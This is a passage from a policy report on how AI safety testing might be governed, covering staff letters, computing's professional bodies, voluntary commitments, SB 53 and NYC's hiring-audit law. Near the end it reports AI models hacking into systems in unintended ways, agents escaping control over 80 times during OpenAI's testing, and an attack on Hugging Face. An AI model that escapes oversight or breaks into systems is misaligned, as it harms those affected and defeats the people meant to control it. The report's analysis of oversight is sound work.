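The signatories made one request, that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" progress in automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately or call for a law making safety evaluations compulsory. They came closest to discussing testing when they described their request as building on existing work to monitor releases of frontier models. Tools for pacing AI development might well include evaluations, since someone would have to judge when to slow down, but the signatories did not specify who would write or run them.

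Some supporters wanted more than this. A week later the US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter in a press release that also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" (Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, would require developers to pause training if they could not meet testing and safety requirements. But he describes the letter as a request to prepare for future coordination, and thinks its wording was as strong as it could be without losing signatures. The signatures therefore show support for a deliberately modest request.

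The signatories disagreed about what should happen next, as The Decoder also reported. In the comments that thezvi collected, one OpenAI employee opposes stopping AI development, while another thinks the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. A third, Jason Wolfe, would start with more openness inside the United States about training, internal use and safeguards. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed as Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. On that view, a testing mandate would not solve the main problem, even if the best scientists in the field wrote the tests.

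The signatories turned to government because, they argued, every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This reason has little to do with how much they trust government. Experts whom Nolan consulted similarly said that the companies want a neutral, government-backed body that can check whether everyone is slowing down and hold them all to the same rules. In Tyran and Feld's voting experiment, people likewise contributed more when they expected others to contribute. An engineer might prefer her colleagues' judgement to a ministry's on every technical question and still want the ministry to impose the rule, because her colleagues cannot bind a rival company, and a survey that measures only trust would miss this motive.

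It is also hard to tell how many other employees share the signatories' views. The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared early signatures with the numbers of employees listed on LinkedIn, and thezvi reproduces his count.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

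About 4 per cent of the three companies' employees signed the letter (1,095 of 26,259). The employee totals presumably include many people in sales, law and administration, so the share of technical staff who signed was probably higher. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about signing or missed the letter. Signing also carried little risk at a company whose leaders approved. Amodei had signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter publicly. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of what staff would do if a manager told them to cut a test short.

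An earlier letter, from 2024, looks more like a conflict between staff and employers. The Hill reported that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, six of them anonymously. They asked companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism of them over risk, and to support a culture of open criticism, but they did not ask for a testing rule. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking out. Their complaint matters for peer standards because colleagues cannot disapprove of a careless test if nobody may tell them about it. In the model, secrecy would lower r, the standing that a team loses when it skips a test.

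In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter about how customers use AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The signatories urged their own employers to resist military pressure to loosen similar restrictions. Engineers who object to this pressure might still welcome safety tests from another part of the government, but they could be somewhat suspicious of a testing body with close ties to the military.

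None of these three requests is for a testing mandate or professional self-regulation. The letters are only part of what staff have said in public, and the signatories were self-selected, so the letters are not conclusive evidence of how the wider workforce would respond to either arrangement.

### From trust to use

The surveys also reach few of the people who would have to follow a testing standard. In the UCL survey, 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The remaining 980 or so worked in industry or the public sector, and O'Donovan and colleagues do not separate frontier developers from other firms. Because they recruited people through published papers, they would also have missed engineers who build and release models without publishing. They warn that researchers' views may become harder to hear as companies, which have reasons for secrecy, come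 to dominate the field.

University researchers' opinions can stand in for those of company staff on some subjects, such as training data, where the two groups gave similar answers. But Pew found a large gap between them on confidence in companies, and engineers' confidence in their own industry would affect how they received its standards. A survey dominated by academics probably underestimates how much company staff trust industry bodies.

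The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed a more relevant group when it asked experts from leading AI laboratories, universities and civil society about particular safety practices. GovAI's *New Survey* reports that the practices with the broadest support had average agreement scores of at least 1.76 on a scale from -2 to 2. Laboratory experts agreed with the proposals somewhat more, on average, than the others, though the groups did not differ significantly on any single practice. The survey is useful evidence that people inside the laboratories endorse safety practices, but it does not show whether their companies follow them.

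An engineer who trusts an institution may not like its test, let alone use it. She may admire a scientific association but find that its protocol takes too long or measures a danger her model doesn't pose. She may also use a test from an organisation she has never thought about because it runs easily on her company's computers. Similarly, physicians may trust the body that issues a guideline without using the guideline.

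The invented example of 100 teams shows how a gain in trust can lead to few extra tests. Suppose that the sixty teams close to their profession come to trust a scientific association more, and that this raises the share of them willing to test under the peer standard from 40 to 50 per cent. That is six more teams. If managers again make room for only half of the willing teams, three more proper tests take place. There could also be no extra tests, if the six teams work for companies that never adopted the standard.

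### What a direct test would require

The most informative study would give teams the same testing protocol but tell some that a scientific society issued it and others that a government agency did. Researchers would then count how many teams used the protocol, and independent testers would judge how thoroughly they had used it. No such study has come to light, though one may exist. Until one is found, the claim that engineers adopt their peers' testing standards more readily than governments' rests on indirect evidence.

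Such a study would be hard to run at frontier developers. If half of the teams given a government's protocol used it, and 60 per cent of those given a scientific society's protocol did, researchers would need almost 400 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rates were 30 and 60 per cent, about 40 teams in each group would be enough. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and teams within one company share managers, software and release dates, so their choices are not independent. Researchers could instead show individual engineers the same protocol under different issuers' names, but that would measure whether engineers endorse the protocol, which is easier than following it in the week of a launch.

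The experiment would also separate the issuer's name from the penalty, although real mandates combine them. To learn what a penalty adds, researchers would need to give every team the same protocol, written by the same people, and penalize only some teams for not following it. Hassabis's proposed testing body would come close to providing this comparison, because its tests would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. Observers could compare the two stages by recording how long developers gave the testers, which version of the model they supplied and how often a bad result delayed a release. They would have to start recording before the tests became compulsory, and the comparison would still be imperfect because models and competitive pressures would change in the meantime.

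## How far have computing's own professional and research bodies changed practice?

Computing's professional and research bodies have already tried several of the methods now proposed for AI testing. They have published a code of ethics, helped to write a licensing exam and required papers to discuss possible harms as a condition of publication. There is little sign that the code or the exam changed how engineers work, and engineers could ignore both and keep their jobs. The publication rule had more force because a conference can reject a paper that doesn't comply.

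### What gives a profession power over its members

A profession has the most power when it controls who may practise, holds members to a duty that overrides their employer's wishes, and can stop them from working if they breach it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Quality assurance* also lists milder features of a profession, such as training, codes of conduct, membership bodies and regular checks of competence. An occupation can have all of these milder features and still be unable to stop a careless practitioner from working.

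Some American engineers are subject to the stronger kind of control. A Professional Engineer holds a state licence to offer engineering services to the public. Knight and Leveson's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* describes the usual route: an accredited four-year degree, an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, four years of experience, a second exam, and recommendations from engineers who already hold the licence. The state can fine licensees or revoke their licences for taking on work beyond their competence, and licensees are legally liable for their work.

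*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compares AI developers with doctors, who share an aim (the patient's health) and owe the patient a legal duty. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and those in private companies owe their main duties to shareholders. They come from many disciplines with different habits, and their professional associations' codes are short and theoretical by medical standards. An engineer who puts the public before her company often suffers serious personal consequences.

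Mittelstadt also points out that people can rarely trace a fault in an AI system to one team member or one decision. This would make discipline difficult even if a professional council existed, because the council would have to choose whom to strike off among the many people who trained a model. His complaint that principles such as fairness are too vague to guide anyone applies less to a testing standard, because an engineer can tell whether she has broken a rule that gives outside testers ten working days.

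The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing researchers and practitioners, enforces its code of ethics, but only against members. Under the procedure in place in August 2022, penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and included bans on attending ACM conferences or publishing in its journals. If a member contested the case before ACM's full council, three-quarters of the council had to agree. ACM could also decline a complaint when another organisation had a "more substantial interest" in the matter, which might well be true of a complaint against an engineer who cut a safety test short on her manager's orders.

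An engineer whom ACM expels can keep working, because her job doesn't require membership. In the compliance model, she loses some standing among her peers (r) but not her livelihood. A publishing ban might hurt an academic much more.

### Licensing software engineers in the United States

In 1993 ACM began working with the IEEE Computer Society, another large computing association, to turn software engineering into a profession. They started to define a body of knowledge, recommend what universities should teach and write a code of conduct. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers decided to license software engineers, making Texas the first state to do so. The board asked the two societies to help set the criteria for an exam.

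In May 1999, ACM's council declared the licensing of software engineers premature and unlikely to solve the problems of software quality. A year later, ACM withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely associated with licensing, according to *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (White and Simons, 2002). ACM still wanted software engineering to become a profession, but held that it could do so without licensing.

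Texas went ahead with licensing software engineers, at first admitting people with at least twelve years' experience without an exam. In May 2002 the board's website listed 44 licensed software engineers. Two Rice University professors wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that after four years the scheme had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". None of their students had asked about it. The professors had been sceptical from the start and relied largely on their own students and graduates, but few people later took the exam, which suggests that they were right.

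The Texas board closed the experience-only route in 2006, and applicants then had to sit an exam in another branch of engineering until a software exam became available in 2013. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018) records that it developed the software exam with the board, the IEEE Computer Society and IEEE-USA. NCEES, which runs the licensing exams, counted 81 candidates over five sittings, and only 19 people registered for the sitting in April 2018. It dropped the exam after April 2019.

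One obstacle was the earlier exam on the fundamentals of engineering, which covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. IEEE-USA acknowledged that many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it. But it probably mattered more that hardly anyone needed the licence. Nearly all states exempted engineers who worked for a company, according to Knight and Leveson, so an employee could write the software for a medical implant without a licence.

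In other branches of engineering, licences are more common where state agencies require a licensed engineer's approval. In 2001 about 40 per cent of civil engineers held a licence, compared with 10 per cent of electrical engineers. Civil engineers often design roads and buildings, and a licensed engineer has to authorise the documents for these projects that go to state agencies. Most electrical engineers never have to submit such a document.

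Professional societies helped write the software exam, and a state made the licence official, but most software engineers had nothing to gain from passing it. The exam's failure therefore doesn't show that engineers reject standards written by their peers.

### The case for licences and the case against

Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*, thought that licensing would force the field to define what a competent engineer should know, and would keep some incompetent people away from systems that could hurt the public. Licensing would also give some assurance to customers who cannot judge technical skill, and an agreed standard of practice would give them grounds to seek redress. He also warned that the decision did not belong to computing, and that other people would write the rules if software engineers refused to help.

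ACM's council decided not to help with the licensing of software engineers because it thought that helping would do harm. According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, a defence of that decision, the council's advisory panel agreed that no test existed that could ensure those who passed would never write dangerous programs. Most of the panel feared that ACM's involvement would persuade the public that engineers knew how to guarantee safety when they did not. A minority thought licensing was inevitable and wanted ACM to help improve it.

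The council set a very high bar, since no exam ensures that a surgeon will never harm a patient. Frailey had already objected that opponents of licensing were demanding a certainty that nobody expects of a university degree. He compared it to medical licensing, which doesn't prevent incompetence but makes it less likely.

The better argument against the Texas scheme was that it applied to consultants and left out the employees who wrote most safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson, whose task force unanimously opposed licensing, added practical objections. Examiners typically took three years to update a test. They used only multiple-choice questions, because candidates had challenged subjective marking in court, and they set the pass mark at minimal competence. A licence also didn't specify a branch of engineering, so holders had to judge for themselves whether they were qualified to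 work on software.

Knight and Leveson also worried about lawsuits. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because theirs was not a licensed profession. Licensing would let such claims go ahead, and juries and insurers might gradually decide what counted as good engineering. They saw this as a danger to engineers' own judgement, though personal liability can also help an engineer stand up to her manager.

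The two sides disagreed most deeply about timing. Some members of ACM's panel hoped that licensing would make the field mature, while the council thought the field had to mature first. The same disagreement applies to AI, where evaluation methods are still unsettled. A licensing exam based on today's methods might lead engineers to agree on the basics, or it might certify them in methods that soon prove wrong.

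NSPE now wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Its position would cover frontier developers' staff only if states dropped or narrowed the licensing exemption for company employees. NSPE represents an established licensed profession, which has an interest in extending licensing. In 1999, several members of ACM's council had a similar worry, that bodies funded by licensing fees saw software as a growth area.

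A narrower plan would professionalise the people who check AI systems instead of everyone who builds them. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) discusses this for AI assurance, though independent checkers bring problems of their own. Professional bodies could also help engineers without licensing anyone. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) recommends that these bodies protect whistleblowers and collect anonymous reports of AI risks from people in industry. This would partly address the personal consequences that Mittelstadt describes, and it could be done without first agreeing what every AI engineer should know.

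### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

ACM revised its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992, and describes it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested that claim on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

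Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that it rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read eleven short dilemmas, mostly drawn from developers' online questions and an earlier study of business students. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

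The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the eleven answers, among students or professionals. Two of the dilemmas resembled well-known scandals. In one, participants could agree to write software that evades a test, as Volkswagen's engineers had done for diesel emissions. In the other, they could copy their employer's data to a personal drive to work at home.

| Group and choice | Shown the code | Not shown the code |
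|---|---|---|
| Students who would write test-evading software | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals who would write it | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Students who would copy the data | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Professionals who would copy it | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

About two in five professionals said they would write test-evading software, which weakens the case for having AI engineers police their own safety tests. Yet 100 of the 105 thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, and hardly any of them would have refused to endorse a code of ethics in a survey.

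The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 27 percentage points, and correcting for the eleven questions asked would lower that chance. A code that changed the decisions of one developer in ten could easily have gone undetected. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no significant effect.

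The comparison group had also heard that their company valued strong ethics, so the experiment measured what the ACM code added to a general appeal to behave well. Participants reported only what they would do, and the two options they were given left out compromises that a real developer might find. The researchers checked whether students had opened or spent time on the background page and found no effect among those who had. For privacy reasons, they did not track the professionals.

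Above all, nobody in the imaginary company enforced the code. The result is evidence that reading a code once has little effect, but it is weak evidence about a code that colleagues discuss, managers apply and a professional body enforces through discipline. Only 39 of the 105 professionals had heard of ACM and knew that it had a code.

Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories, and none of them was willing to write the test-evading software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may respond better to a real case with visible consequences than to a general code. But the researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

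### When publication depends on a statement

A research conference has leverage over researchers that ACM's code lacks, because they need to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering good and bad consequences for society. The organisers wanted authors to consider harmful uses of their methods and what might happen if the methods failed.

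The conference required a statement and told reviewers to check whether it addressed the subject adequately, but would not reject a paper solely because the statement was poor. The conference gave authors little official guidance, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), and other people wrote two unofficial guides. An author unsure what to write could therefore satisfy the rule with a few safe sentences. This could lead to the kind of symbolic compliance Edelman found among employers, even though researchers had written the rule for other researchers.

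Reviewers could separately flag a paper for ethical concerns. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that thirteen papers reached this stage. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data sets. Removing a data set changes the research itself, so this requirement is better evidence of an effect on practice than the impact statements are.

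Still, eleven papers is a tiny number for a conference of that size, and *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers 1,898 statements from the same year. Most papers may have raised no serious concern, or reviewers may have missed many that did. The count of rejected papers also leaves out risky projects that researchers avoided because they expected trouble, an effect of the rule that would not appear in the reviews.

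Researchers have since studied what the statements contain. The largest earlier study examined a sample of 300 for whether authors described good or bad effects, how specific they were and how certain they sounded. *AI Ethics Statements* extends this work to all the statements and considers how far authors engaged with the task. Such studies can distinguish thoughtful statements from empty ones, but they cannot show whether writing a statement affected the research, which was usually finished by the time the author had to describe its consequences.

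A conference can also impose requirements only on the papers submitted to it. An academic may need a NeurIPS paper to get her next job, but a company can release a model without submitting anything to reviewers. If reviewers ask for an expensive safety test, a developer can publish on its own website instead.

### Uptake, quality and usefulness

Counting documents makes any reporting rule look more effective than it is. Model cards, for example, are short documents in which developers describe a model's purpose, training and test results. A developer can publish one with the testing section nearly empty. Even a card that accurately records tests helps only its readers if the team had already planned those tests, because the format has not made the team more careful.

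The same distinction matters for benchmarks, the shared sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. A good score on a capability benchmark, such as one in mathematics or programming, helps a company sell its model, and a bad one shows engineers what to fix. A bad score on a safety benchmark may delay a launch and embarrass the company. If developers reported scores on their peers' capability benchmarks far more often than on their peers' safety benchmarks, respect for fellow researchers could not explain the gap, because researchers write both kinds.

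In computing, practical consequences explain whether people followed professional rules better than deference to the peers who wrote them. Professional societies helped write the licensing exam for software engineers, but few people took it because few needed the licence. Researchers did write impact statements for NeurIPS, because the conference would not otherwise have considered their papers.

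Who writes the tests could still matter indirectly. Engineers who run tests every week know which ones crash, which take too long and which give the same result whatever the model does, so they may write tests that colleagues find useful.

But usefulness to engineers is a poor guide to which safety tests matter most. An engineer will gladly adopt a test that finds bugs before customers do, but she has less reason to welcome one that takes two weeks, usually finds nothing, and stops the release when it does find something. Peers can make such a test easier to run and harder to fake, but it mainly benefits people outside the company, so the engineer and her manager may need some other reason to run it.

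## Have AI developers kept voluntary testing promises better than legal duties?

A public promise or a legal duty can give a company a reason to run a test that mainly benefits outsiders. Since 2023, AI developers have made several of these promises to governments, and a few laws have begun to require testing or disclosure. The developers' record on their promises is mixed, with plenty of evidence that they kept the parts that help sell a model but much less that they kept the parts that cost money or could delay a launch. There is less evidence about legal duties, and the testing law that researchers have studied most closely applies to employers in New York City, not to frontier developers.

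### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The first commitment was to red-team models, using both staff and outsiders, for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. The companies also promised to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run), reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish reports on what their models can do. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

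Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories. They took 30 yes-or-no indicators word for word from the eight commitments and searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

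The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
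| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The highest average is slightly misleading because companies that make no audio or images mostly got those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent. The lowest average has two values because the paper gives Palantir 0 per cent for weight security in the text and 100 per cent in a table. That score accounts for the whole difference, and weight security has the lowest average either way.

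The red-teaming scores are the most relevant to testing. Seven of the sixteen companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming, and eight had published evidence of external red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered all the risks on the White House's list. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five reported safety evaluations. This gap fits the suspicion that companies publish test results more readily when they help sell the model.

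A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have red-teamed its model thoroughly without releasing the results. Companies also have good reason to withhold some information, since a detailed account of how they protect their model weights might help someone steal them. A company could also earn points without doing careful work, because the researchers relied on companies' own documents and gave credit for fairly modest steps. Some companies judged themselves more leniently than the researchers did. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, although the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond public disclosure.

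The scores also have no baseline, so even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed anything. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 would have scored as well as one that started because of its promise.

### Company safety frameworks

Developers have made more specific promises in their own safety frameworks. A framework names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and describes how the company will test for them and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that May, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Those commitments centered on similar frameworks and spread the idea beyond the companies that had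 started it.

Anthropic's policy had an unusually clear stopping condition, a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company that withdraws a pledge before having to act on it has not technically broken it, but a pledge that can be withdrawn when it becomes burdensome gives outsiders little protection. In the compliance model, a rival's progress raises c, the burden of testing or pausing, and a voluntary framework has no legal penalty to offset the increase. The only motives left for complying are the staff's belief in the pledge and the disapproval of peers if the company breaks it.

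One argument for the change is that a pledge a company would not honour under pressure misleads the public. A pause by one developer might also achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. "Pacing the Frontier" argued that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. If that is right, a voluntary framework may work well for tests that take a few days but badly for a decision that would lose a company its place in the market.

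### The accord and the Paris call of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole arrangement. They also agreed to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, in response to a series of incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

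The accord adds no legal requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also sets no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to write standards and best practices. Until they write them, each company can choose its own evaluator and tests. The resulting standards would be a form of industry self-regulation.

Six weeks later, on 9 November, several governments and companies announced the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

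The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), which draws on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists ten companies, including Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The others are in the table below. The civil-society organisations LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri also signed. The governments of the United States and China did not. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan spoke in support of international work on risk, but their countries are not on the list.

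| Company | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
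| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four of these promises. A "No" does not always mean a company refused. The White House may not have invited Amazon or Microsoft to sign the accord, and the Paris call remains open to new signatories.

It is too early to judge whether the companies will keep either agreement. The accord will be easier to assess if the companies name their auditors and publish at least some of the auditors' findings. Otherwise, outsiders will have to infer what the companies did from what they chose to publish, as with the 2023 commitments.

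### New York City's law on hiring software

Even when a test is compulsory, outsiders may not be able to tell who has done it. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or assess staff for promotion. Every year, they must hire an independent auditor to test whether the software disadvantages people of a particular sex, race or ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

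For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

Most of the employers that published nothing may have been within the law. An employer must commission an audit only if the software replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example if its score carries more weight than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer might also use no such software, or send its notices to applicants by email, as the law allows. Others might be breaking the law because they have never heard of it or have decided to hide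 a bad result. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The study calls this "null compliance", because it could count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law.

The proportion that complied is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 267 employers used software that the law covers. If 20 did, and all 14 audits came from them, 70 per cent of the covered employers published an audit. If 130 did, the figure falls to 11 per cent. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said it had chosen not to use such software for New York jobs, although it used it more widely, so the law changed that employer's behaviour without producing an audit.

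Employers with poor results also had a good reason not to publish them. Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias, but federal law prohibits discrimination. A common rule of thumb treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80 per cent of the most-selected group's rate. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that level. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market do worse, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A discrimination case could cost far more than the maximum fine for a single continuing violation, which was $547,500 a year, so some employers probably risked less money by breaking the disclosure law.

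More audits appeared later, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had gathered 44 public reports by early November 2024. That number does not measure how fast compliance grew, because Gerchick's team looked for every public report, while the students searched a sample of employers.

The city's enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review of it by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. City officials had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department responsible. Staff had also failed to consult the city's technology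 office. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to train staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

In the compliance model, the detection rate p must have been very low, even for faults in documents that anyone could read. This is a serious warning for AI testing laws, because the most important faults in a safety evaluation rarely appear in the published summary. But some of New York's problems would not recur with frontier developers. The city had to find an unknown number of employers among thousands, most of which lease software they cannot easily inspect. A regulator of frontier AI would have a short list of companies, each with full access to its own models.

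### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has a clearer scope, so a developer would find it hard to argue that it did not know whether the law applied. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its testing provisions apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

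Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, each of these large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists the framework's required contents, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

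But SB 53 lets developers decide what their tests cover. A California State Assembly analysis explained that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the bill's text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature aimed to increase transparency and accepted that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

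The law therefore turns a company's own promise into a duty, and that duty is only as strict as the promise. If a developer's framework gives outside testers ten working days before each release and the company allows them only four, the state can seek a penalty. If the company first rewrites the framework to promise four days, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but lowering the standard does not break the law. The duties that Mondaq lists would not stop a developer from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did a few weeks after the law took effect.

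This design gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague or modest frameworks, since every extra promise is another way to break the law. It also gives staff some new protection. An engineer can tell her manager that cutting the test short would now be illegal, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report concerns. This partly addresses the complaint of the thirteen current and former employees who wrote in 2024 that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet.

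SB 53's effect is hard to see in what developers publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by mid-2024, well over a year before the law took effect, so the existence of those documents in 2026 doesn't show whether the law works. Its effect should be easier to see where voluntary practice was weaker. Only five of the sixteen White House signatories had published safety evaluations by the end of 2024, whereas a large developer must now publish its risk assessments with each new frontier model. A useful study would check whether these reports contain more detail than those the same companies published voluntarily for earlier models.

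### The case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither claim is under SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, though these are incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed attacks.

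OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims, so they are not evidence that OpenAI broke any law.

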